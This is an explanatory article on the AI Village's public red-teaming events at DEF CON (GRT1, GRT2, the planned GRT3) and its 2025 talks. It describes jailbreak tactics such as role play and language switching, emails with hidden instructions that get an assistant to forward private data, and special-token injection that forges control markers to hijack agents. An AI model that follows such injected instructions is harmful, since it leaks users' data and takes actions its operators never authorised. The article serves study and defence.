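# The AI Village at DEF CON 33 (Las Vegas, August 2025)

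## The AI Village and its public red-teaming events of 2023 and 2024

The AI Village is a volunteer group that runs the artificial-intelligence area at DEF CON, a yearly hacker convention in Las Vegas. It is best known for its Generative Red Teams, events at which members of the public try to make language models (the systems behind chatbots) misbehave. The village put on the first, GRT1, in 2023 and the second, GRT2, in 2024. It announced a third for DEF CON 33, which ran from 7 to 10 August 2025. (AI Digest's "AI Village", an experiment with AI agents, meaning models that act through tools, is unrelated.)

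DEF CON draws tens of thousands of people, who spend much of their time there on activities other than talks. DEF CON's almanack for 2024 lists more than 20 official contests, including a race to build the machine that chills beer fastest. A village is a volunteer-run area at the convention with its own activities and talks on one subject, such as car hacking. Companies and government agencies often help pay for the villages.

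### The village and who runs it

Sven Cattell, a data scientist with a doctorate in algebraic topology, founded the AI Village in 2018. He co-chaired it that year with a colleague named Clarence, and said in the recorded *Opening Remarks* that they had set it up as a non-profit in California. The organisers had about 50 proposals for talks and had written about 50 puzzles for a capture the flag (CTF), a contest in which players score by solving security challenges. They believed it was the first CTF about machine learning.

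Cattell remained the village's public face for years, but his title has changed. By April 2026, AI Village's *Leadership Team* page listed him as founder and lead of GRT3, no longer as co-chair. It listed Lauren Putvin, another data scientist, as steering committee lead, and Emanuel Gawrieh, a senior security engineer at Google, only as "R&D Labs Lead". However, Gawrieh's Sessionize speaker profile from the same month, *Emanuel Gawrieh*, listed him as co-chair as well. AI Village had added that title to its own site by June and used it again in its programme for DEF CON 34 in August 2026.

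Gawrieh was co-chair by April 2026, but these pages don't show when he took the title, or when and why Cattell gave it up. They also don't list a second co-chair today, though the title implies one. Cattell seems to have stayed with the village. He continued to lead GRT3, and his biography on the site still describes him as running the village "ever since" 2018, though that seems inconsistent with the new titles and may be outdated.

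### What red-teaming means

Red-teaming means acting as an adversary or a careless user to find a system's flaws before others do. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice back through military war games to the Catholic Church's devil's advocates. In computer security, a red team examines a whole organisation, including its staff and procedures. With language models, the term has come to mean only typing prompts until the model produces something it shouldn't. Some security professionals dislike this use of the term. One told Singh and colleagues that most of what is called AI red-teaming is ordinary checking that a company ought to do before release.

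Jailbreaks and prompt injections come up constantly. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its own rules, for example by wrapping a forbidden request in a bedtime story. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in the model's input, and the model follows it as an instruction. Prompt injection works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and everyone else's text in the same stream, whereas older computer systems can keep commands separate from the data they act on.

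Security practice also includes purple teams, in which attackers and defenders work together and learn from the results, and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report valid flaws. Singh and colleagues recount that most companies were more likely to threaten hackers than to pay them until firms such as Google and Facebook made bounties normal in the early 2010s. The AI Village wanted to bring this culture of cooperation and bounties to machine learning without repeating the decades of hostility. It had already hosted a public bounty for finding bias in an algorithm at DEF CON 29 in 2021.

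### GRT1: fifty minutes with a chatbot

Before 2023, AI companies did most of their red-teaming in private. Cattell argued against this in the announcement of GRT1 by AI Village (2023), saying that the problems were too diverse to fix until many more people knew how to test a model. The village set out with SeedAI and Humane Intelligence to teach a few thousand people how to do this in one weekend.

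Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied models. Microsoft also took part, and Scale AI built the testing platform. According to CyberScoop's on-site report, *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, it took the White House's involvement to persuade the companies to participate. The Biden administration had announced the event in May 2023, when the president and vice-president met the companies' leaders. Alan Mislove, then an official at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, writes that his office also helped to design the challenges. The organisers based these on the office's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of five principles for protecting the public.

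The format was a capture-the-flag (CTF) contest in which each player had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible, without knowing whose model they were using. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' slide deck, lists all the challenges. They included extracting a hidden credit card number, getting the model to make an arithmetic error, getting it to say that a nonexistent mountain range was real, and persuading an AI system administrator at a fictional company to grant the player administrator rights. Players submitted the conversations they thought had succeeded for grading and earned points for those that were accepted.

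*More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers' press release on Business Wire, reports that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. These contained 164,208 messages, slightly fewer than the headline figure, and the players typed only about half of them; the rest were the models' replies. The credit card was the most popular target, with 2,350 conversations. In the least popular challenge, with 191, players had to show a model treating a minority group inconsistently through overcorrection. The winner, a Stanford student named Cody Ho, had 21 of his 24 submissions accepted and received a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

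Much of what worked relied more on deception than on technical hacking. One player told a model that he was a historian with a PhD and insisted until it produced a response agreeing that the First Amendment includes a right to violence. An eleven-year-old got detailed directions to a nonexistent volcano.

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the summary of the organisers' later analysis, in which Victor Storchan and four co-authors report that the most successful tactics (role play, asking for a story, speaking with authority) were hard to tell apart from ordinary prompting. If that is right, people with no bad intentions can steer a chatbot into telling them what they want to hear just by chatting normally. This is probably the most useful finding from GRT1, and it applies to how people talk to models in general.

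### Why a single bad answer teaches so little

The results were much less useful to the developer of any particular model, because a language model's output is partly random. The GRT2 judges later noted in AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* that if a system behaves properly 99 percent of the time, it takes about 100 tries, on average, to catch it misbehaving. GRT1's models sent roughly 82,000 replies. At a failure rate of 1 percent, some 800 of those would be bad even if no player had any skill. A model ten times as reliable would still produce about 80 bad replies, and anyone looking only at the bad replies could not tell the two models apart.

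Judges accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42 percent (the organisers' own slide lists 45.39 percent, which doesn't match its counts). Players submitted a conversation only when they thought they had won, so the percentage measures how well they judged their own success, not how often the models failed.

Comparing models was also difficult. The data didn't show which company's model was in each conversation. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied a model with additional filters. Cattell told CyberScoop that the agreements with the companies were "more constraining than I'd like".

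The expert judges also could not always agree on what counted as a failure. In one challenge, players had to make a model assert that some people are less valuable than others, and one player got a model to rate doctors above other professions. Some judges took this as a remark about the profession's value to society. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who was judging, thought the model had ranked people, since who gets to become a doctor is not random.

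GRT1 still had value because it was largely an educational event, and 220 of the players were community college students, many of whom would otherwise never have encountered such a test. It was a weak way to learn about models, and the village itself later concluded that the contest had uncovered no previously unknown flaws.

### GRT2: attacking the model card

The organisers made most of these objections themselves when they designed the second event. In AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, they wrote that a vendor could dismiss any single example as statistically irrelevant. Participants in 2024 would instead have to show a tendency by producing an evaluation, which is a set of inputs for a model and the code or rules that score its outputs.

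The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and a second model called WildGuard screened for harmful requests and replies. The organisers measured tendencies against the model card, a document stating a model's purpose, limits and measured performance. They defined a "flaw" as any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope stated in the card.

Suppose the card gives a refusal rate of 95 percent for toxic questions about minority groups (one of its figures was of this kind). One answered question would not contradict the card, because that rate implies about five answers in every hundred questions. Ten answers in a hundred would be stronger evidence against the figure, because a model that did refuse 95 percent of the time would give at least that many in only about three out of a hundred such tests.

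The organisers preferred "flaw" to the security term "vulnerability" because harm from a language model often involves no attacker. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' paper on GRT2, gives the example of lawyers who harmed themselves, their clients and the court by filing briefs containing cases that a chatbot had made up.

Staff from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, acted as the vendor on site for two days. They assessed whether each reported problem was important, supported by the evidence, and in conflict with the model card. They paid for reports that led them to change the documentation. Volunteers helped participants argue their case. The system logged every prompt and reply, so nobody could run a prompt fifty times and show the judges only the three failures, a kind of selection that GRT1's format had encouraged.

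Most of the early reports were single jailbreaks, and the panel sent them back. During the first day the judges raised the main bounty tenfold, to $500, and added a $50 tier for a single interesting prompt. Participants soon began mass-producing jailbreaks for $50 each, and by the end of the day the judges had excluded jailbreaks from the lower tier. McGregor and colleagues still think the small payments were worthwhile. They describe a security engineer who was annoyed by both decisions but kept going, learned to demonstrate systematic failures, and earned $2,350.

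In all, 495 people took part and prepared 200 flaw reports, and the panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 pot.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has described in some detail how he produced one of the winning reports. He earned a first bounty for a jailbreak that got past the guardrails by switching between languages and output formats. After talking with an organiser, he decided to attack the model card instead. He noticed that the card did not mention legal advice, and he began asking OLMo about laws that do not exist. In one prompt he posed as a lawyer with a food-truck case and asked for a summary of Nevada's "AI Sanitation Bill", and OLMo supplied a summary and a bill number.

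He wrote eight prompts of this sort, all highly likely to produce false legal information, and submitted them with statistics. The judges liked the report but wanted 20 different prompts, so he wrote 12 more. He won the prize for best single submission, and the panel amended the card to warn that the model may accidentally give professional advice and is no substitute for a qualified person.

It is a good piece of work, and it also shows how much depended on the documentation. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that the Allen Institute already disclaimed legal advice in other documentation, which the participants never saw. The organisers had also deliberately kept the model card thin and its claims lofty so that there would be something to find. The amendment did not change OLMo itself, which would presumably still have summarised the same imaginary bill. The organisers expected later versions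 of the model to benefit from the reports, but at first the amendment protected only people who read model cards.

The jailbreaks call for similar caution. While reviewing reports, the panel discovered that the event's version of WildGuard was more permissive than they had expected. When it detected a harmful request, it did not block the reply outright but prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, which OLMo could fail to follow. Many of the reports therefore reflected how the two models were connected for the event. McGregor and colleagues conclude that documentation should describe the performance of the whole system, since that is what people use.

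Outside observers approved of the change. CSET (2024) called GRT2 "less flashy and more procedural" than its predecessor and welcomed the added rigour, but noted that the event still relied heavily on human judges working through the weekend. The 200 reports kept a whole panel busy, even though it could call on legal experts who happened to be there. A company with millions of users would get far more reports, on far more subjects. The event also depended on the evaluations behind the model card being sound, which the organisers came to doubt.

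## Generative Red Team 3: asking the crowd to test the evaluations

On 24 May 2025, Sven Cattell announced a third Generative Red Team for DEF CON 33. The second, GRT2, had left the organisers worried that a faulty evaluation could give false assurance about a model. So in AI Village's full announcement, *Generative Red Team 3*, they offered to pay people who could show that an evaluation contained errors or left something out.

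### Why the organisers thought red-teaming was broken

AI Village opened the shorter announcement on its DEF CON 33 page with the sentence "AI red teaming is broken". It argued that small teams run the evaluations and make discoveries slowly, that finding every flaw before release is practically impossible, and that a large crowd can do better than a few experts. Developers overlook some attacks that they could in principle have foreseen, such as a person evading an AI system by wearing a cardboard box. Other attacks appear only after release, as when people began hiding prompt injections in images. Software companies handle both kinds with disclosure programmes and bounties, so that outsiders keep looking for flaws as long as the product is in use.

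The first two events had drawn crowds, but vendors could not easily use the findings at scale because someone had to read every conversation from GRT1 and every report from GRT2. McGregor and colleagues liken judging one GRT2 report to a small peer review. A corrected evaluation would be easier to use because a vendor could run it on the next version of the model.

Cattell made the case at greater length in "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", a chapter of the almanack that DEF CON produced about its 2024 convention. He writes that evaluations, like ordinary software tests, check for known problems, whereas red-teaming searches for unknown ones. Policymakers ask vendors to "red team" their models before release, but in practice vendors run a set of evaluations and report the results. Even the largest companies can't afford datasets that cover every use of a language model. He also argues that public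 red-teaming of a model "is not possible", although he had just run two public red teams. His reason is that the documentation is too fragmented to establish what the model is supposed to do, so a tester can't tell a flaw from intended behaviour.

Cattell proposes disclosure programmes that treat evaluations themselves as possibly flawed. He expects that people will always be able to break these models, so he wants security work to make each break difficult and short-lived. He compares this with medical device law, which, as he describes it, requires vague "best efforts" from makers before release but sets detailed requirements for disclosure programmes. The almanack's editors partly disagree, noting that the US Food and Drug Administration has 48 pages of guidance on the security of such devices, much of it about design. They want AI companies to put more effort into secure design too. Cattell's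 position overlaps with theirs, since he also wants developers to begin by writing down a model's uses and restrictions.

Cattell also has a commercial interest here. He runs an AI security company, nbhd, whose *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security* makes the same argument to businesses, using the example of a customer-service chatbot that might offer to sell someone a truck for $1.

The evidence that crowds do better is mixed. GRT2's top earner had never heard of model evaluations before the event. Cattell also writes that participants produced better evaluations on security topics than the existing ones, though he gives no figures for the comparison. But McGregor and colleagues report that the vast majority of submissions attacked the claims about filtering harmful content. Hackers evidently look for the flaws that interest them, so a crowd of nurses or tax advisers would probably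 find different ones.

Small teams also work faster now than they did when the village wrote its announcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, describes an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to harden its own models against prompt injection and considers too effective to release. A company with such a tool has less need of a crowd to find prompt injections. It still needs people to decide what else could go wrong, and the case for a crowd is strongest for that task. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) points out that automated testing frameworks can't make that decision for their users.

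### The announced design

GRT2 had used one language model and its filter. For GRT3, the organisers planned to bring several models, each built for a different task and each with a model card describing its purpose and restrictions. The performance figures in the cards would come from open-source evaluations, so participants could read the inputs and the code that scored the outputs.

Participants would then look for faults in those evaluations. The organisers did not expect an evaluation to include every possible input, only enough to justify confidence in the model. A useful finding would have to undermine that confidence by showing either that the evaluation scored some outputs wrongly or that it lacked some important kind of input. The village would pay bounties for both. It was also building open-source tools that would let people submit a fix along with the complaint, as programmers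 do with open-source software.

The tools would have needed to let participants label a model's outputs by hand as, say, safe or unsafe, which GRT2 did not. Participants in 2024 had to describe their judgements in a free-text box. The organisers had supplied some automatic scoring, but McGregor and colleagues found it "more confusing than useful". They consider hand labelling the most powerful possible improvement to the system.

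The announcement doesn't name the models or the evaluations, and it gives no amounts for the bounties.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model card lists a 95 percent refusal rate for harmful prompts because the evaluation's scoring code counted 190 refusals to 200 such prompts.

One participant reads the 190 responses counted as refusals and finds 19 in which the model apologised and then did what the user had asked. Perhaps the code only looked for phrases like "I'm sorry". The correct count is 171 refusals out of 200, or 85.5 percent. The number of harmful answers rises from 10 to 29, although the model has not changed.

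Another participant notices that all 200 prompts are in English and adds 100 in Korean. The model refuses 60 of the Korean prompts, bringing the total to 231 refusals out of 300 and lowering the refusal rate to 77 percent.

| Version of the evaluation | Refusals | Prompts | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 190 | 200 | 95% |
| After correcting 19 scores | 171 | 200 | 85.5% |
| After adding 100 Korean prompts | 231 | 300 | 77% |

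The 77 percent figure depends on how many Korean prompts the participant happened to write. With 400 of them, refused at the same rate, the model would have refused 411 of 600 prompts, or 68.5 percent, without being any worse. It would be better for the card to give separate figures of 85.5 percent for English and 60 percent for Korean. A combined figure is useful only if somebody knows how often people write to the model in each language.

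A real gap of this kind came up at GRT2. In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, Farley, the security engineer who won $2,350, reports finding that small changes to the text of a harmful prompt often stopped the model from refusing it. The panel added a note to the model card that such changes could reduce the refusal rate for malicious requests from a nominal 90 percent to between 66 and 72 percent. Under the GRT3 design, the altered prompts could have become part of the evaluation, and developers could then have run them on later models too.

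### What became of the event

GRT3 does not seem to have taken place at DEF CON 33 as planned. On 6 August 2025, the day before the convention opened, the AI Village home page still advertised it as part of the programme. In a notice added above the full announcement by 8 August, the village said that GRT3 would run "online in about a month with partners" and that anyone interested could sign up for an email. The original invitation to take part at DEF CON remained below the notice.

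A month later would have been September 2025. The notice was still on the site, unchanged, on 15 September 2026. In June 2026 AI Village's overview page linked to a recap of GRT1 and to GRT2's event page, but had only the announcement for GRT3. Web and news searches have found no date for an online run, no named partners and no results. It may have happened, since a small event for people on a mailing list could have left no public trace. But the village wrote at length about the first two, and it would be strange to hold a third and not mention it.

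The village's pages don't give a reason for the change. One guess is that the organisers were short of time. They had put GRT2 together in three months by adapting four existing pieces of software, and GRT3 was announced less than eleven weeks before the convention, with more models and new tools to prepare.

Moving online would have given participants more time. Farley ran out of time to finish his last report at GRT2 and asked for the next event to be longer or for the judging to continue after the convention. But McGregor and colleagues believe GRT2 would have failed if the judges had not been able to talk to participants in person. Their spot checks also found several reports whose arguments did not match the data. For an online event with prize money, they recommend a reputation system that filters out people with a record of bad submissions.

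Reports of AI flaws still lack a common format. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that their forms had from 7 to 53 fields and used incompatible categories. Someone whose finding affects several companies may have to fill in several of these forms. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including one from the AI Village, and built a form that produces a single machine-readable report for many recipients. The form is for flaws in AI systems, so a person who finds a mistake in an evaluation's scoring code would presumably still have to write to whoever maintains the code.

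### Who would judge a disputed evaluation

The GRT3 announcement doesn't mention judges. At GRT2 they came from the model's developer and its safety partner. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) had argued that a vendor should not have sole authority over whether a flaw is real, particularly if nobody else can check. In the scheme it proposes, the vendor first examines whether the samples support the report and then whether the behaviour violates the model card. If the vendor rejects the report, the submitter can appeal to an independent panel, which can ask for the vendor's data and examine it privately if it is confidential. Cattell and colleagues expected few cases to get that far. They planned to try out an independent panel at GRT2, but according to McGregor and colleagues, the vendor's own panel made the decisions.

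This kind of appeal works for a dispute between one user and one vendor, but an open-source evaluation also has a maintainer, and several companies may quote its results. In the invented example, the model's developer has an obvious reason to resist a fall from 95 to 85.5 percent, while a competitor whose model never apologises before complying would welcome it. The organisers haven't explained which of these parties would make the final decision.

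Clear rules would prevent some of the arguments. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts, and scoring the request separately from the response. An apology followed by harmless general information would then get a different score from one followed by working instructions. The paper also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. The evaluation in the example has no legitimate requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100 percent.

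Deciding which gaps matter is harder. In *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, Shea-Blymyer (2024) asks whether a card with a promised refusal rate of 95 percent needs an update if the model refuses only 90 percent of toxic questions about left-handed people. Someone who tests enough groups will eventually find one that looks bad. If a model refuses 95 percent of the time for every group, and a participant tries 20 prompts on each, about one group in 13 will show a rate of 85 percent or lower by chance.

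Cattell and colleagues would let a vendor reject a report on statistical grounds like these, subject to appeal. They also suggest that once a certain share of users rely on a model for some purpose, the model card should cover that purpose even if the developer never intended it, though they don't specify the share. By that standard, the missing Korean prompts would matter if enough people wrote to the model in Korean.

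Judges may also lack the knowledge to grade a submission. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* describes a rehearsal for GRT1 at Howard University, where Cattell found several submissions that he could not grade because he lacked the cultural background. He concluded that one person could do the first sorting but that final grades needed more than one. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, has a formal rule of this kind in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, where three randomly chosen judges review each submission and two must approve it. A vote doesn't help, though, if none of the three understands the subject. Shea-Blymyer recalls that GRT2's judges had trouble grading outputs in Japanese and Korean, and that the organisers began to require English on the second day. That rule would have excluded the Korean prompts in the example.

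McGregor and colleagues write that if an organisation isn't prepared to judge reports about some use of its model, it should consider prohibiting that use. Few makers of general-purpose chatbots would want to prohibit uses on those grounds.

### Whether public fixes invite training to the test

Once a fix is public, a developer can train on it. Training the model in the example on the 100 Korean prompts until it refuses them all would raise its score to 271 out of 300, or 90.3 percent, even if it became no better at refusing other harmful requests in Korean.

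The organisers' proposals make this more likely. Cattell and colleagues say one advantage of their scheme is that vendors could add accepted reports directly to their training and testing data. They also want vendors to rerun old reports periodically, since a flaw that disappears in one version of a model can return in a later one. This is a sensible way to catch returning flaws, but if the vendor has trained the model on the same prompts, a pass is weak evidence about how it handles similar ones.

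The GRT3 announcement doesn't discuss the problem. The organisers' best answer would probably be that an open evaluation would keep changing as people added to it. NIST, the US standards agency, argues for red-teaming competitions on the related grounds that attackers constantly adapt, so security evaluations have to change as well. The organisers' answer would hold only with a steady supply of new prompts. A single weekend or online event would produce one batch, and developers could train on it soon afterwards.

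The maintainers could also publish half of the new prompts and keep the other half hidden for testing. But then participants couldn't check the hidden half for mistakes, and finding mistakes was the purpose of GRT3. The maintainers could solve this by releasing each hidden batch after a year and replacing it with a new one, if enough volunteers came back every year to write the replacements.

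## The talks: how AI red-teaming should be designed and reported

The AI Village also had talks at DEF CON 33. At least two covered how to design a test of a model and what to report afterwards, much the same questions GRT3 would have put to the public. Another explained how an attacker can take over an AI agent by forging the markers that separate the parts of its input.

### Which talks were the village's

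The list of talks below is almost certainly incomplete. No official list for 2025 has turned up, so this one relies on speakers, an attendee and other villages. AI Village's event page for DEF CON 33 advertised only GRT3 and a demonstration called Deepfake Karaoke, whereas for DEF CON 32 the village published a daily schedule and pointed visitors to a page of talks (AI Village, 2024).

Naz Bozdemir's *DEF CON 33*, the main attendee account, places two talks at the AI Village. Bozdemir works for HackerOne, which sells AI red-teaming, so the speakers' own material is a better guide where it exists. The source for a third talk is a speaker's page, Shala's *Hijacking AI Agents with Special Token Injection (STI)*.

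A talk's room doesn't show which village it belonged to, because several villages shared a set of rooms called the Creator Stages. Aerospace Village's *DEF CON 33 Talk Schedule* puts all of that village's talks there, and Bug Bounty Village (2025) held sessions there too. A talk's subject doesn't show its village either. Semgrep's *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026) counts 105 talks at DEF CON 33 that were mainly about AI, 11 percent of the total, and Wall of Sheep's *PHV Creator Stage Talks at DEF CON 33 Schedule* shows that a talk on detecting deepfakes belonged to the Packet Hacking Village, not the AI Village.

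| Talk | Speakers | Whose talk it was |
|---|---|---|
| AI Red Teaming as an Evaluation Process | Jessica Ji and Evelyn Yee | AI Village, according to Bozdemir |
| AI Red Teaming for Everyone | Monica Carranza and Chang Mou | AI Village, according to Bozdemir |
| Hijacking AI Agents with Special Token Injection | Robert Shala and two colleagues | AI Village and AppSec Village, according to Shala |
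| Assessing the Capabilities Gap Between Foundation Models and Cybersecurity Experts | Justin W. Lin | Unclear (Creator Stage) |
| Deepfake Image and Video Detection | Mike Raggo | Packet Hacking Village |

### Red-teaming as one kind of evaluation

Ji and Yee spoke for CSET, which had written about the earlier Generative Red Teams. They presented red-teaming and benchmarking as the two main ways to evaluate a model. A benchmark measures how well a model does on a fixed set of tasks, whereas a red team can change its approach as it learns what works.

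That freedom leaves the organisers with many decisions to make before testing starts, and two exercises that are both called red-teaming can differ on all of them. Ji and Yee's list of these decisions, as Bozdemir reproduces it, begins with the threat model, which covers the risks to test for, the kind of person the testers imitate and the limits of the exercise. The organisers also choose how many testers to use, how expert they are, what access they get, and how much time, money and computing power they can use. They pick a version of the system, with or without its guardrails. They decide what counts as a success, how to summarise the results, how much of the work to automate and which software to use.

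In a follow-up article on testing tools, CSET treats the threat model as the decision that shapes all the others. Its example is a bank that hires a red team to break into its vault. If the bank is worried about burglars, it might give the team lockpicks and rope. If it is worried about a con artist who talks an employee into opening the vault, personnel files would be more useful, and lockpicks would get in the way because an employee might notice them. A bank that tests for the wrong intruder may end up with a false sense of security.

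The article also describes a company assistant that can read and send email. An example based on that assistant, with invented figures, shows how two tests can give different results. One team sends it 1,000 emails with hidden instructions to forward private data, and the assistant obeys 20 of them, so the team reports an attack success rate of 2 percent. A second team imitates a persistent attacker who sends 50 such emails and needs only one to work. If each email has an independent 2 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. The assistant is equally easy to fool in both tests, but a manager who saw only the first report would probably be much less worried. A real attacker would also learn from the failures, so 64 percent may be too low.

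Neither team would find out whether the assistant might wreck the company's systems by itself while doing an ordinary job for an honest employee. CSET makes this point about prompt injection tools in general: they simulate an attacker, so they don't test for failures that happen without one.

CSET had been working towards this position since a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. Writing about the workshop, CSET (2025) argued that red-teaming can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none, so the results apply only to the time and conditions of the test. People tend to hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe.

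The article suggests testing a model with and without its guardrails, since otherwise nobody can tell how much the guardrails contribute. It also suggests comparing the prompts that defeat different versions of a model by their edit distance, a measure of how much two texts differ. If a tiny change to a forbidden request gets past the old version but only a complete rewrite gets past the new one, the new guardrails are probably better. But edit distance can be a poor measure of effort, since translating a request into Korean changes nearly every character and takes only a few seconds.

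CSET also wants testers to examine whole systems, because a model connected to a search engine or a weather service can fail in ways that the model alone would not. GRT2's organisers had reached the same conclusion after their trouble with WildGuard. Testing a whole system is harder, so CSET suggests specifying the few things a model may do instead of listing everything it may not.

### What the tools leave out

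For the follow-up article, CSET examined 23 red-teaming tools and related resources, 18 of which could run tests against a model directly. The tools ranged from benchmark-style tools to evaluation harnesses. Benchmark-style tools come with a fixed set of prompts and are easy to run. The article's example is Garak, a program from the chip company NVIDIA that concentrates on prompt injection. It had nearly 120 kinds of attack when NVIDIA researchers demonstrated it at the AI Village in 2024. Evaluation harnesses, such as Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute, let testers build almost any test, but the testers have to supply the prompts and write code. People who can't program are largely limited to the threat model the tool's developer had in mind.

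More than half of the evaluation tools used another AI model to score the answers. None explicitly provided for human scoring, which was the improvement GRT2's organisers most wanted in their own system. CSET found nothing in the tools' documentation about how reliable the AI scorers were.

This matters most when failures are rare. Suppose the email assistant fails 20 tests out of 1,000, and the AI scorer catches 18 of those failures but wrongly marks 2 percent of the 980 good responses as failures. That adds about 20 false alarms. Although the scorer would be right about 98 percent of the time, the tool would report a failure rate of roughly 3.8 percent, nearly double the true rate, and more than half of the reported failures would be mistakes.

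A tester could find the mistakes by reading the log of prompts and responses, but not from the percentage alone. Companies and organisers mostly report percentages because they are easy to compare. CSET acknowledges that long logs are hard to use and suggests that AI could help summarise them. Those summaries would also need checking.

### The case for common reporting

Ji and Yee argued that red-team results will remain isolated anecdotes unless testers adopt a common vocabulary and reporting standards. They described a "virtuous cycle" in which comparable reports lead to better evaluations and help governments and companies decide what to buy, deploy or regulate. The argument is plausible, since a reader who knew the number of attempts and the definition of success in the two tests of the email assistant could convert one result into the other.

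Companies have reasons to keep the details private. Some are proprietary, and describing how a company looks for weaknesses may help attackers. CSET reports that workshop participants from companies, government and universities all still wanted more openness, and it proposes that a body such as NIST collect good practices for common kinds of test. It also considers making developers liable for harm, which would give them a reason to test more thoroughly. However, the harm from a model's output is hard to price, and a company could improve its testing under such a law without publishing anything.

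For CSET, Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 people who do AI red-teaming and looked for themes in their answers. Colin Shea-Blymyer is the GRT2 prizewinner who asked OLMo about imaginary laws. They presented the study, *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, as a poster at the AI Village in August 2026. The tester's organisation and the threat model were the main influences on how an exercise was set up. The testers agreed that a report should cover the threat model, the method in detail, the harms that the testing produced and information people can use to reduce them.

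Seventeen interviews can establish what some practitioners want, but not that such reports lead to safer models, which nobody seems to have tested yet. Longpre and colleagues built a standard form for reporting a flaw, whereas CSET's four headings describe a whole exercise, including one that found nothing. In that case the threat model and the method are the most important parts, because "We found no leaks" means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried to find them.

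### Google's three tiers

Carranza and Mou, from Google's red team, divided AI red-teaming into three tiers, which were adversarial testing, adversarial simulation and capabilities testing. Bozdemir, the only available source for the talk, names the tiers without defining them. As security people generally use these terms, adversarial testing of the email assistant would mean trying many attacks to see which work. An adversarial simulation would follow one imagined attacker, perhaps a competitor who wants the customer list, through every step from the first email to the theft, and the route might not involve the AI. Capabilities testing would examine what the model can do, such as write working malware, regardless of who uses it.

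The division helps with planning because a simulation takes far more work per attack than a batch of hostile prompts. Bozdemir notes that a team may run short of resources if it starts too broadly, or miss system-wide risks if it starts too narrowly.

Including capabilities testing is debatable. CSET had complained a few months earlier that people cause confusion by using "red-teaming" interchangeably with capability elicitation, which means testing a system to learn what it can do. The two kinds of test measure different things, since a model that is very good at writing malware might still refuse every request for it. Google's scheme at least gives them separate names.

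Carranza and Mou also wanted more people to learn red-teaming, and Google had recently helped the training company Hack The Box create a course, *AI Red Teamer*. It has 230 sections on subjects including prompt injection, attacks on the privacy of a model's data and software supply chain risks. The company rates the course as hard and aims it at cybersecurity professionals, although the talk's title described red-teaming as "for everyone". At GRT1, by contrast, a community college student could sit down at a laptop and start testing models.

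The evidence of a skills shortage comes mainly from companies that sell the remedy. Hack The Box's *Leading the Agentic Era* promotes the course with the results of a contest that HackerOne built and Hack The Box hosted. Most participants managed the basics, but almost none could carry out multi-step attacks or get through layered defences. That may well be true of security staff generally, but Bozdemir's praise for the course comes from inside this partnership.

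### Special token injection

Shala, a co-founder of the Kosovan security company Sentry, described a weakness in how applications prepare text for a model. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces, or tokens, and replaces each with a number. Most tokens stand for words or parts of words, but developers reserve a few as control markers, which show where the operator's instructions begin, where a user's message ends or where the model is calling a tool. The model learns in training to treat text differently depending on the markers around it.

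If an application tokenizes a stranger's text together with the rest of the prompt, characters in that text that spell out a marker may become the same number as a real one, and the model can't tell them apart. An email could then seem to end halfway through, with the rest appearing to be an instruction from the operator. In an ordinary prompt injection, by contrast, the attacker's request still appears to be part of the email.

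The consequences are worse with an agent than with a chatbot because an agent can act. Shala lists unauthorised tool calls, changes to the agent's basic instructions, and false information that persists into later steps or spreads to other agents. An attacker can also keep the model generating text indefinitely, which costs money. Shala compares the weakness to software bugs of the early 2000s. The obvious parallel is with websites that let visitors type database commands into a form. Programmers learned to prevent this by keeping the visitor's text separate from the commands.

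The same remedy works here. The application can have the tokenizer treat all outside text as ordinary characters and add the real markers itself, so that a forged marker breaks up into harmless fragments. Deleting anything that looks like a marker is less reliable, because markers vary between models and a developer may miss some. The application's developer is responsible for this fix, which fits a distinction Jason Ross of Salesforce drew in another DEF CON talk. According to Bozdemir, Ross described jailbreaks as attacks on a model's guardrails and prompt injections as attacks on the application's logic.

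Separating the markers doesn't stop ordinary prompt injection, and a model may still respond to text that resembles a marker. Developers therefore also need to limit what a hijacked agent can do. Rich Harang, a security architect at NVIDIA, recommended in 2024 that they trace where data comes from, decide which sources to trust and give an application only the permissions it needs. For example, an assistant that can't send email outside the company can't be tricked into emailing the customer list to a stranger.

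### People and agents on a university network

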